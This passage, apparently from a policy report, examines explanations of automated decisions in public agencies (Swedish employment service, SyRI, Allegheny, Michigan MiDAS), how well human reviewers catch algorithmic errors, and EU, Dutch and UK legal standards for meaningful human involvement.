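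Even the main result is doubtful, because participants made different numbers of decisions in each condition. Bias here means the gap, in either direction, between a participant's accuracy for one group and for the other. Someone with no bias at all will still show a gap by chance, and the gap will usually be larger over fewer decisions. The last column of this table gives the average gap to expect from unbiased people who are right 60% of the time:

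| Condition | Decisions per person | Reported accuracy gap by race | Gap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8 | 26.6 points | 27 points |
| Balanced advice | 16 | 16.7 points | 19 points |
| Balanced advice with chart | 32 | 11.1 points | 14 points |

Chance alone would therefore produce a decline much like the one in the experiment. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the unequal numbers would not matter, but this calculation suggests they did. A better test would give every participant the same number of decisions in each condition and use real advice with a chart of its actual bias. Until then, the experiment gives little reason to expect such charts to make parole boards fairer.

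### The Swedish employment service

An AI system used by Sweden's public employment service is a more detailed example of how explanations work in practice. In 2020 the service launched a support programme called Prepare and Match and used the system to recommend which jobseekers should join. A neural network, trained on 1.1 million past profiles, estimated each person's chance of finding a job within six months. The system combined this estimate with how long the person had been unemployed to place them in one of three groups: close enough to the job market to manage alone, suitable for the programme, or too far from the job market for it.

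Caseworkers formally made the decisions but were told to follow the recommendation in most cases. They had to contact a special working group to override a negative recommendation. The service used LIME to rank the factors behind each recommendation, and showed the top ten to caseworkers and the top four to jobseekers. One sample letter to a jobseeker listed the main factors "in your case" as the length of her unemployment, her unemployment history, her city and her working time.

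Berman and colleagues found that this was misleading, because the service had programmed the system to put the length of unemployment first in every list, however much it mattered in the particular case. For someone who had been out of work for years, the estimated job chance probably mattered more. The letter also did not say whether living in her city had helped or hurt her, and it left out the job chance and the thresholds that determined the result. Among the long-term unemployed, someone with a 5% chance and someone with a 45% chance could both be judged too far from the job market, although the second was close to qualifying. A person would want to know how close they were before disputing the result.

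The system also sometimes reversed recommendations at random for people near a threshold, so that the service could study the programme's effects. This is a reasonable method, but a list of personal factors could not be the true explanation for a reversed recommendation.

The evidence that the LIME rankings were themselves unfaithful to the model is weaker. Berman and colleagues asked for access to the model, but the service refused, citing the risk of manipulation and cyberattacks. They therefore inferred the problem from LIME's known weaknesses and did not test it on Swedish cases. Their analysis covers the first version of the programme, which a second version replaced in April 2023.

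The neural network may not have been worth its complexity. The service reported that the system was right for 68% of past jobseekers. Of two simpler models the service had tried, a basic formula was right for 66% and a combination of a decision tree and six formulas was right for 74%. The comparison is not exact, because the simpler models predicted how long people would be unemployed. A rule that everyone needed support would have been right for 82%, although the system could not match that rule because it had to stay within limits on places and budgets.

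The service could have sent a more useful letter if it had used a simple formula. Berman and colleagues propose an example in which a jobseeker's need for support is 4 on a scale from 0 to 10, and the programme takes people who score from 3 to 7. Her long unemployment added five points, her search for part-time work added two, and the good local job market subtracted three. She can see how each fact affected her score and how close she is to either limit. If she is actually looking for full-time work, she can see that her score should be 2, which is too low for the programme.

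### Can people contest a model they cannot read?

Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR*, argues that only readable models can support a real right to an explanation. SHAP and LIME approximate a complex model, so their account of a particular decision is not guaranteed to be accurate. A person who relies on that account may dispute the wrong fact, or accept an unfair decision because the explanation sounds reasonable. Douglas concludes that the law should allow fully automated decisions only from interpretable models. He accepts that complex models tend to be more accurate, but the Swedish figures suggest that agencies should test this rather than assume it. Berman and colleagues, citing the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, point out that readable models can take more expertise and effort to build, which may be the larger obstacle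 for a public body.

An imperfect explanation can still help people find errors. If SHAP highlights a payroll record, the claimant can check it and discover that it belongs to someone else, whether the record's true contribution was 0.25 or 0.15. Staff can also look for patterns across thousands of cases. For example, if "recent change of address" raises scores sharply in one town, staff might discover that the council renumbered its streets last year. The explanations would have led them to a fault in the data that accuracy figures might not reveal.

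Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different uses of explanations. An explanation used as a lead can sometimes be wrong, because someone will check it against the file, but one given as the official reason for a refusal has to be true, and an approximation may not be. If an agency can't show that a post-hoc explanation is faithful, it should not give that explanation as the reason in the letter. An official should instead decide the case from the facts and the law, and give those grounds. The reply is also weaker if only the agency sees the explanations, because the claimant is often the one who knows that the payroll record isn't hers.

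A formula that anyone can follow can still produce wrong decisions, as Robodebt's did. Some disputes are also about values rather than how a system works. *The perils and pitfalls of explainable AI* (de Bruijn, Warnier and Janssen, 2022) discusses SyRI, a Dutch system that combined personal data from many agencies to look for fraud and marked whole neighbourhoods as suspicious. The government could have explained how it chose the neighbourhoods, but that would not have answered people's objection to being treated as suspects at all.

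## Do human reviewers catch wrong outputs?

When critics question an AI system, agencies often reply that an official makes the final decision, as the Home Office does about its asylum summaries and the DWP about its benefit models. This answer is reassuring only if officials correct more of the system's mistakes than they introduce.

### A simple error model

Suppose an AI system gets a share *e* of cases wrong. Reviewers correct a share *d* of its wrong outputs, but they also change a share *f* of its right outputs into wrong ones. The error rate after review is:

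final error rate = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first term is the errors that reviewers miss, and the second is the errors that they introduce. Review therefore lowers the error rate only if:

*d* > *f*(1 − *e*) ÷ *e*

If a system is wrong 10% of the time and reviewers wrongly change 2% of its correct outputs, review reduces the total number of errors only if reviewers correct more than 18% of the system's errors (0.02 × 0.9 ÷ 0.1).

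Suppose two offices each review 1,000 draft decisions, of which 100 are wrong, and reviewers in each office wrongly change 18 of the 900 correct drafts. Reviewers in the first office catch 50 of the wrong drafts, which leaves 50 + 18 = 68 errors, or 6.8%. Reviewers in the second office are busier and catch only 10, which leaves 90 + 18 = 108 errors, or 10.8%. That is 8 more errors than if they had signed every draft unread.

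An *override* is a reviewer's decision not to follow the AI's recommendation. In this model, review helps if more than half of the overrides are right. In the first office, 50 of the 68 overrides were right, but in the second only 10 of the 28 were.

The more accurate the system, the harder it is for reviewers to improve on it. If it is wrong 2% of the time and reviewers wrongly change 2% of its correct outputs, they have to catch 98% of its errors just to break even. If it is wrong 1% of the time and they wrongly change the same share, even catching every error would not be enough. Breaking even is much easier when most outputs are wrong, as with the fraud flags at the benefit office described earlier. About three quarters of those flags were wrong, so staff who dismiss 2% of the correct flags break even by catching fewer than 1% of the false ones. But those staff see only flagged claims,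 so they can't find the wrongful claims that the system missed.

The model treats all errors as equally bad. If wrongly refusing a claim does five times as much harm as wrongly paying one, the agency should count each wrong refusal five times. The model also compares review only with an AI system working alone, so it doesn't show whether officials would have done better without the system.

### Trusting the system too much or too little

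Automation bias lowers *d*. It can lead to errors of omission, where someone fails to act because the system raised no alert, and errors of commission, where someone acts on the system's wrong advice. The opposite tendency, *algorithm aversion*, raises *f* because people reject a system's advice even when it is better than their own judgement.

Automation bias can cancel out the benefit of good advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more or less than 25% of a tissue sample, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and giving up a right answer in 38. The study reports an automation bias rate of about 7% (38 ÷ 560), but the rate among cases where the AI was wrong must be higher, because the 560 include cases where it was right. Time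 pressure did not make these errors more common, but it seemed to make them larger.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a much bigger experiment, with 2,784 participants, that measured both missed errors and spoiled answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites it in a passage on automation bias, and adds that the strength of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. The participants were online workers who looked at tables from company reports and decided whether an AI had extracted the right figure for greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had written the AI's supposed suggestions themselves, and four of the seven that counted towards the results were wrong.

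Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the task's definitions to recognize. In one table, only 21% of participants accepted a correct suggestion, because they needed to know an accounting distinction to see that it was right. Caseworkers may similarly find it easier to spot a mistyped income than a payment the system has classified under the wrong rule, like Ines's late overtime.

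Overall, participants were right about 67% of the time. Accepting every suggestion would have been right only 43% of the time (three in seven), so their review helped. It might not have helped with a more accurate system. People who catch 60% of wrong suggestions and wrongly overrule 23% of right ones would also score about 67% on this task, but they would raise the error rate of a system that is wrong 10% of the time to about 25%. They might behave differently, though, once they noticed that the system was usually right.

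Beck and colleagues also required half of the participants to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. These participants rejected fewer suggestions overall, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct suggestions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions the first effect but not the second. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but the difference disappeared in a fuller statistical analysis.

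Participants who liked AI missed more errors than sceptics did and were less accurate. But more than half of the suggestions were wrong, which gave sceptics an advantage. Sceptics also rejected more correct suggestions, which would cause many more mistakes with an accurate system. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference, perhaps because it was only £0.75 or because the task was hard.

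### The European Commission's experiment

A reviewer can check an emissions figure against a table, but discrimination is harder to see in a single case. The European Commission's research centre tested whether professionals would resist discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan.

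The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and played a game in which they could repay as much of a loan as they liked. The professionals saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. They earned more if the person they chose had done more sums or repaid more money. The researchers assigned them to three conditions:

| Condition | Professionals | How the AI treated gender and nationality | Whom the professionals favoured |
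|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 460 | No advice | Women, and Germans |
| "Fair" AI | 474 | Ignored both | Neither sex, but still Germans |
| "Generic" AI | 477 | Strongly favoured men, and favoured Germans less strongly | Men, and Germans |

The researchers told people in the third condition that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate, but these people still followed its advice as often as others followed the fair AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. It also notes that the fair AI reduced gender bias, which in this experiment was a bias against men.

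Gaudeul and colleagues describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The professionals chose the applicant with the higher AI grade only about 55% of the time, even when the gap was two points. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Yet the generic AI reversed the direction of their gender bias. A small influence on each decision can have a large effect over many decisions. If an office made 10,000 choices between a man and an equally good woman and chose the man 55% of the time, men would get 1,000 more places than women.

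The professionals' own preferences also affected their choices, about as much with either AI as without one. An agency therefore can't assume that a fair system will prevent staff from making unfair decisions, or that fair-minded staff will offset the effects of an unfair system.

This may not fully carry over to officials. The participants were experienced professionals, and 55% often used decision-support software at work, but they judged strangers from six facts and earned only a few euros. They had no case file, no statute to apply and no duty to write reasons that a court might read. Their pay also rewarded picking productive applicants, with no penalty for discriminating. An official who has to justify a refusal under a specific legal rule may be more careful, so the 55% should not be used to predict how often officials would follow advice.

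The failure to react to the warning is more likely to carry over to public officials. Even if they know that a system uses nationality, they would also find it hard to act on that knowledge, because any one recommendation may look reasonable. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. Officials with targets to meet could well do the same.

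### Following advice that fits a stereotype

People may also show *selective adherence*, which means accepting advice when it matches a stereotype or an existing belief and resisting it otherwise. Gaudeul and colleagues cite experiments on this by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc.

In the first experiment, participants received a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. They were no more inclined to follow it when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert, so they showed no sign of automation bias. A second experiment varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants tended to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert.

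When Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the test with Dutch civil servants, they found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. They suggested that the then-recent childcare benefits scandal had made officials more aware of discrimination. If so, the scandal's effect could fade. Their evidence of selective adherence comes from the general public, not from officials.

If reviewers catch fewer errors for one group than for another, an average catch rate would hide the difference. Suppose a system wrongly flags 100 claimants from the majority and 100 from a minority, and reviewers clear 60 of the first group but only 20 of the second. They have caught 40% of the errors overall, but 80 innocent people in the minority still face an investigation, compared with 40 in the majority. The reviewers created this gap, since the system made the same number of mistakes about each group.

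### Laws that rely on the reviewer

Many governments nonetheless rely on human review as a safeguard. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasize that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

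His first criticism is that most research suggests people can't do what these policies ask of them. A rule against solely automated decisions is easy to avoid, because an agency can add an official who approves everything. Giving officials discretion often fails too. Police in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often reject the advice of risk tools, typically by detaining people the tools recommended releasing. They have also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

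His second criticism is that a promise of human oversight makes a flawed system look acceptable. Two US state supreme courts allowed risk scores in criminal sentencing partly because judges kept their discretion. If the tool is wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the judge or caseworker who followed it.

Green proposes two stages of "institutional oversight" for government algorithms, without banning them or removing people from decisions. First, the agency must justify in writing why it should use the algorithm, with evidence that its planned form of human review works. If the algorithm violates basic rights or does not suit the decision, adding a reviewer does not make it acceptable. The agency then publishes this justification and may use the algorithm only after public review and approval.

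The second criticism is more convincing because it holds even if some reviewers are good at their job. An agency that has never measured *d* and *f* doesn't know whether its reviewers help, and Green would require it to find out. This is difficult with a new tool, because there is no evidence about how staff will use it until they have tried it. The agency would first need to run a trial on old cases. Green's first criticism is broader than the evidence supports. Much of the research he cites tested people on unfamiliar tasks, and he only briefly mentions a study in which child-welfare staff overrode many errors.

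### Experts doing their own work

Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, looked for reasons why experiments on AI advice disagree. They counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four of the latter tested experts on tasks that matched their real work. Most of the studies that did find the bias used online workers with no stake in the result, or experts on tasks outside their normal work. Three tested experts on realistic tasks, and these found much weaker evidence of automation bias. (The groups add up to ten, not nine, so the count is slightly unreliable.)

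This suggests that laboratory results overstate how uncritical officials are, but only a handful of studies support it. Many of the studies that found automation bias also asked people to make predictions, such as whether someone would reoffend. Ziadeh and Knoche think people rely on AI more when making predictions because predictions are harder. It is therefore hard to separate the effect of expertise from that of the task, which matters for officials who review risk scores because they are experts making predictions.

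A more recent experiment compares trained and untrained people on the same task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) asked 236 cadets at the US military academy West Point to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. The cadets received advice, described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. They switched about 40% less often than members of the public of similar age and education. They also switched nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested as when told it was still in testing, while this information made little difference to the public.

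Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training may explain this. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at the task. They were right 77% of the time in practice rounds, compared with 52% for the public, who were close to guessing and so had good reason to take advice. The public also took the test three years earlier, in 2022. The result is still relevant to government, because an official who could not decide a case alone is in much the same position as the public in this experiment.

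### Faulty scores in Allegheny County

The best evidence on real officials comes from a software fault at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which calls to investigate. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has shown them a score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of a child's removal from home is high enough, the tool labels the case a "mandatory" investigation, and staff need a supervisor's approval to decline it. For a time, the software miscalculated some inputs and displayed incorrect scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later calculated the correct scores and compared them with staff's decisions.

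Staff took the tool into account but did not rely on its displayed score alone. Before its introduction, they investigated 58% of the cases that would have qualified as mandatory. Afterwards they investigated 71% of such cases, while the overall share of calls they investigated stayed at around 45%. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30% of the others. When a case should have carried the mandatory label, they were about as likely to investigate it whether the displayed score was high or low.

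Staff were less good at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases that the tool labelled mandatory, and 57% of those it had labelled mandatory by mistake. They therefore overrode 43% of the wrong labels, compared with 34% of all mandatory labels. If every override of a correct label were a mistake, the overrides would have reduced errors only if more than about 40% of the labels were wrong, because only then would more than half of the overrides have been right.

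That assumption is too harsh on the staff, because the score was never meant to determine the decision. A caller might have described something that made an investigation unnecessary, or another investigation might have just ended. The "correct" score is also just the one the model would have produced without the fault, and the model predicts removals and repeat calls, not mistreatment itself. The study therefore shows that staff noticed many faulty scores, but it doesn't provide a reliable value for *d* or *f*.

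Some independent evidence supports the reviewers' judgement. When social workers investigated calls whose score of 11 to 15 was too low, they offered services in more than half of the cases, compared with 15% for other calls in the same range.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the good results. Staff could hear the allegation and look up the family's records, so they could still find the correct information when the model's input was wrong. They had also made these decisions for years without a score, and it is unclear whether someone hired after the tool arrived would do as well. The tool did not explain its scores. An explanation could have exposed the fault or persuaded staff to stop checking the records. Most of the scoring errors were also small, so the study is weaker evidence of how staff would handle a system that was badly wrong.

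### Michigan's fraud findings

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to identify fraud and set penalties. It decided some cases entirely by computer and referred others to an investigator. The state later reviewed the cases of people who had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results:

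| Who handled the case | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) gives a higher figure of 93% for the first group. That figure comes from an early stage of the review, which covered just over 20,000 computer-only cases, according to the Associated Press (2017).

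We can't conclude from these figures that investigators halved the error rate. The cases that went to an investigator may have been stronger from the start. The review also included only people who were penalized, so the table omits anyone an investigator cleared.

The published results are consistent with investigators having caught about 86% of the wrong cases sent to them, or none. Suppose that 850 of every 1,000 cases sent to investigators were wrong, the same share as among the computer-only cases, and that investigators upheld all 150 right ones. For 44% of the resulting penalties to be wrong, they must have upheld about 118 wrong cases and cleared the other 732, a catch rate of 86%. But if only 44% of the cases sent to them were wrong, investigators would have produced the same figure by upholding every case.

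The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), covers 14,454 cases with some staff involvement, of which the agency had reversed 6,872. In 72% of those reversals, the agency had originally averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter to show that they had worked in weeks when they claimed benefits. Robodebt involved nearly the same mistake, and the US Department of Labor later disallowed this use of averaging. An investigator who accepted the agency's method would have confirmed the wrong result, however carefully they checked the arithmetic.

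In another 15% of the reversals, the agency reached the claimant and obtained new information. Investigators might have caught at least some of these errors earlier if they had managed to speak to the claimant.

The state says that in most reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The computer could establish an overpayment from records, but intent was much harder to infer. This does not excuse the penalties, and by August 2017 the state was refunding more than $20.8 million.

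### What an agency can expect from its reviewers

The studies don't support a single figure for how many errors reviewers catch. They give some reason to trust experienced staff who can see the original evidence and know how to decide the case without the system, as in Allegheny. There is much less reason to trust reviewers who see only the system's output, or who apply the same mistaken rule as the system. Michigan's investigators, for example, could have worked hard and still upheld thousands of unsound findings.

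Reviewing cases one at a time is also a poor way to find discrimination. The professionals in the Commission's experiment knew that the AI favoured men and still shifted their decisions towards its choices. An agency can detect discrimination by comparing results across groups. It needs to compare the final decisions as well as the system's outputs, because reviewers can add their own bias.

None of these studies measured both *d* and *f* for officials making real decisions, against a reliable record of the right answers. An agency that relies on its reviewers therefore has to measure both rates on its own cases. Until it does, the safest estimate of the error rate after review is a range that includes the system's own error rate and some higher values.

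## What makes human review more than a signature?

Reviewers can correct a system's mistakes only if their agency gives them the means. In the EU and Britain, those means also affect which legal rules apply, because a decision counts as automated unless an official has real influence on the result. If she only signs it, the agency needs special legal authority or extra safeguards.

### What the law counts as involvement

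Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing a benefit has a legal effect. The article allows such decisions if a contract requires them, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorizes them and contains suitable safeguards. Public bodies usually have to rely on a law. According to *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a commentary by the law firm Bristows, the Court of Justice reads Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes the right.

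An agency can't avoid the prohibition by adding someone to click "approve". In their guidelines, European data protection regulators warn against "fabricating human involvement" and require more than a "token gesture". *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), draft guidance from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), quotes both phrases and explains what real involvement takes.

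The Court of Justice's SCHUFA ruling, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), concerned a woman who was refused a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score but kept secret how it weighted the factors, and said its customers made the actual decisions. The German court that referred the case saw a gap in the law, because SCHUFA would not have to explain the score if its customers made the decisions, and the lender could not explain it without knowing how SCHUFA had calculated it.

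The Court of Justice held that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract, in the wording quoted by Michalsons, another law firm. Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that the Court relied on the German court's description, in which a poor score almost always led to a refusal. The ruling makes it risky for an agency to argue that a score is harmless because someone else signs the letter, though it does not directly settle cases where one office in an agency produces the score and another decides.

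The ruling added to a Dutch debate about the tax office's use of software to select returns for checks. In *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), the data protection authority advised that such selection needs no specific law if the consequences for people follow only after meaningful human intervention. But being selected can itself be a significant consequence. In *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025), the authority accepted that a light, routine check normally is not. It took a different view if the same people face extra scrutiny year after year, such as chronically ill people with low incomes and high medical deductions.

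Britain replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone or predict their behaviour. Ministers can declare, with Parliament's approval, that particular arrangements do or don't count as meaningful. For the intelligence services, the test is only whether a person had an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision, so it would be met even if the official never used that opportunity.

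The Act also allows more automation. The main remaining restriction covers decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. An agency may automate most other decisions if it informs people and lets them comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention. Public Law Project, a legal charity, objected that this removes an existing right for most decisions. Many disability benefit decisions would still fall under the restriction because they use health data.

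British guidance is still developing. The data protection regulator published a new draft in March 2026, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton. LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London councils, recommends timely, meaningful and competent review.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand a system's limits, watch for automation bias and disregard or reverse an output. Like Article 13, it applies from 2 December 2027. A system can meet these requirements even if its reviewers have no time to do these things, so how the agency organises review matters as much as the software.

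### Five conditions for real review

The Dutch authority completed its guidance in July 2025 (Digital Government, *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making*, 2025). The draft lists dozens of questions for agencies, most about one of five conditions.

Reviewers first need formal authority to depart from the output and a practical way to do so in the software. In one of the draft's examples, a manager sees that a performance alert concerns the wrong employee, but nobody has taught him how to change it in the system. Reviewers also need some room for judgement. For *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties*, Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues (2025) interviewed staff at 11 Dutch public bodies. Some pointed out that an official who must follow a fixed decision tree adds little to a computer following the same one,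 and that the computer may be fairer and make fewer mistakes.

Reviewers must also have access to the evidence behind the output. A misplaced comma can make an amount look fraudulent, and an address field may be blank because the person's address is protected. A reviewer can recognize both from the form, but not from a risk score alone. Reviewers should also be able to consider facts the system never used, which sometimes means contacting the claimant.

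The third condition is knowledge of the system's typical errors. A reviewer should know roughly how the system works, how often it is wrong and which groups it flags most, but she doesn't need to follow the mathematics. An Austrian court has ruled that organizations must train reviewers not to adopt results uncritically. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests sharing the work among a team when it requires both legal and technical expertise. One of the Dutch bodies now recruits more highly educated decision staff because it wants them to think critically about the output.

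Reviewers also need enough time. The draft sets no minimum, because complex decisions take longer than simple ones, but it warns against daily quotas. The authority told the tax office that if reviewers are under time pressure or the system is unclear, a reviewed decision may still legally count as solely automated.

Finally, reviewers should not face a penalty for overriding the system. Staff at Polish job centres could correct the profiles that an algorithm gave to unemployed people, but rarely did. The system recorded every change, and a trainer had warned them not to make corrections "because the Ministry will check it". An agency still has to check its reviewers' work, but an honest mistake should not lead to punishment. Overriding and approving should also require similar paperwork. If staff have to justify every override in writing but can approve an output with one click, approving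 is the easier and safer choice.

### Suspicion without a reason

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials manually reviewed the applications that the tax authority's risk model selected. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that these officials received no information about why the model had rated an application as high-risk. One of the model's risk factors was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.

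An official who knows only that a file is high-risk cannot test the suspicion. Suppose the model selects a mother's application mainly because she isn't a Dutch citizen. If the official knew this, he could see that it was no evidence of fraud. But if he sees only the risk score, he may keep looking until he finds a missing signature or a late payment to the nursery, and then take it as confirmation of the score. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that people tend to give too much weight to what they see first, so a label such as "potential fraudster" can influence how they judge everything after it.

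Hiding the selection from reviewers completely may work better. One of the bodies that Drouen and colleagues interviewed uses an algorithm to find clients who might need extra support, and adds some clients at random. Its advisers see neither the scores nor which clients the algorithm chose, so they can't prejudge anyone by a score. The DWP does something similar with requests for benefit advances. In the childcare cases, by contrast, officials knew that a file had been flagged as suspect but not why. An agency should either show reviewers the reason for a flag or hide the flag from them.

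Some Dutch agencies have not solved this problem. An interviewee at one agency said staff get no explanation of what the system did, which falls just short of what the authority asks for. Another acknowledged that intervention can amount to adding one's initials, in which case the official is still doing what the computer decided. Drouen and colleagues relied on the agencies' own accounts and did not examine the tools in use, so they could not establish how common this is.

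The tax office told the authority that people intervene for over three quarters of its more than 100 selection tools, and that nobody does for nearly 15%. The authority replied that the tax office still had to establish whether the intervention was meaningful. In February 2026, in *Bijlage 1 bij Brief Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak selectie-instrumenten*, it also questioned the tax office's definition of meaningful intervention, which focused on whether the reviewer can judge if a selection was justified. The authority wants reviewers to be trained, to have all the relevant data and to be able to change the decision itself. The tax office plans to finish testing its potentially riskiest tools by 31 December 2026.

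### Four ways to organize review

An agency that meets the five conditions still has to decide who reviews which cases and when they see the output. The Dutch draft recommends several methods but reports no trials of them, so the evidence for each is mostly indirect.

One method is to have the reviewer judge the case before seeing the AI's answer. This gives the agency an independent opinion to compare with the output. Reviewers can still abandon a right answer after seeing the AI's advice, as experts in the tumour-cell study sometimes did, so it is safer to record the first judgement and send disagreements to a second person. The method saves little time because the reviewer does the whole job anyway, so it best suits decisions with severe consequences or a sample of ordinary ones.

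Agencies can also concentrate review on uncertain or high-stakes cases. In the earlier example of a tool that decides 1,000 appeals and gets 100 wrong, 68 of the errors were in the 200 hardest cases. If reviewers catch half of the errors they see, they would catch 34 by reviewing only those 200 cases, about two thirds of the 50 they would catch by reviewing all 1,000.

This works only if the system reports lower confidence when it is wrong. Robodebt's formula gave no sign that averaging worked less well for Priya, the student in the earlier example, than for a worker on a steady wage. An agency should also review cases where a mistake would do great harm, such as stopping someone's only income, whatever confidence the system reports. Reviewing a random sample of the rest would show how many high-confidence errors remain.

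A second person can also check a sample of approvals. Suppose reviewers approve 900 outputs, and a colleague decides 100 of those cases again without seeing the first result. If five approvals are wrong, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 11%. That suggests about 45 errors across all 900 approvals, of which the check has corrected only five. The check is therefore much more useful for measuring the quality of review than for improving it. It also misses errors that both people make, as when Michigan's investigators accepted the averaging of wages.

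The most direct test of reviewers is to insert known errors and count how many they catch. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens calls this mystery shopping. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, their detection rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 72%. The agency should also include outputs it knows are correct, to measure how often reviewers wrongly change them.

Errors planted to test reviewers have to resemble real ones. The online workers who checked emissions figures were much better at catching spelling errors than errors of definition, so an agency that plants only spelling errors will overrate its reviewers. Agencies should plant the errors in copies of closed cases, so that no claimant receives a false decision. Staff should know that the tests exist and that they won't be punished for failing one, because monitoring can make people less willing to question an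 algorithm.

Reviewers who see only flagged cases may also develop a distorted view of the public. An interviewee at one Dutch body said that staff who see only offenders begin to think people in general are inclined to break the rules. The body therefore adds randomly chosen cases to the flagged ones, although checking them is expensive.

### Why an override rate proves nothing alone

Agencies often cite how frequently staff override a system, because the software can count this automatically. But the rate combines good overrides with bad ones. In the symbols of the previous section, it is:

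override rate = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Here *e* is the system's error rate, *d* is the share of its wrong outputs that reviewers correct, and *f* is the share of its right outputs that they spoil. Suppose two offices each review 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong:

| | First office | Second office |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs corrected | 45 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Right outputs spoiled | 5 of 900 | 45 of 900 |
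| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Errors after review | 60 | 140 |

The override rates are identical, but review removes 40 errors in the first office and adds 40 in the second.

A change in the rate is just as ambiguous. If it falls from 5% to 1%, the system may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped reading. A target would make matters worse, because staff could meet it by changing correct outputs. The Dutch draft sensibly treats the rate as a starting point for investigation.

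In the legal argument after SCHUFA, an override rate close to zero could suggest that staff draw strongly on the output, but careful reviewers of a very accurate system would produce the same rate. An agency therefore needs other evidence that its reviewers are really involved, such as records of how often they caught planted errors and which documents they opened.

### How many reviewers does it take?

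Suppose an office handles 1,000 cases a week and each review takes 20 minutes, the middle of the range that Nevada expects for its draft rulings. The reviews take about 333 hours a week. If each reviewer can spend 30 hours a week on cases, the office needs slightly more than 11 reviewers, or about 13 if they are absent 15% of the time. Rechecking 50 approvals and planting 10 errors each week would add 20 hours.

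If the office has only four reviewers, they have 120 hours, or about seven minutes per case. That may be enough for a short form, but not for a long file. In the Home Office pilot, caseworkers took about 49 minutes to review an asylum interview transcript even with an AI summary.

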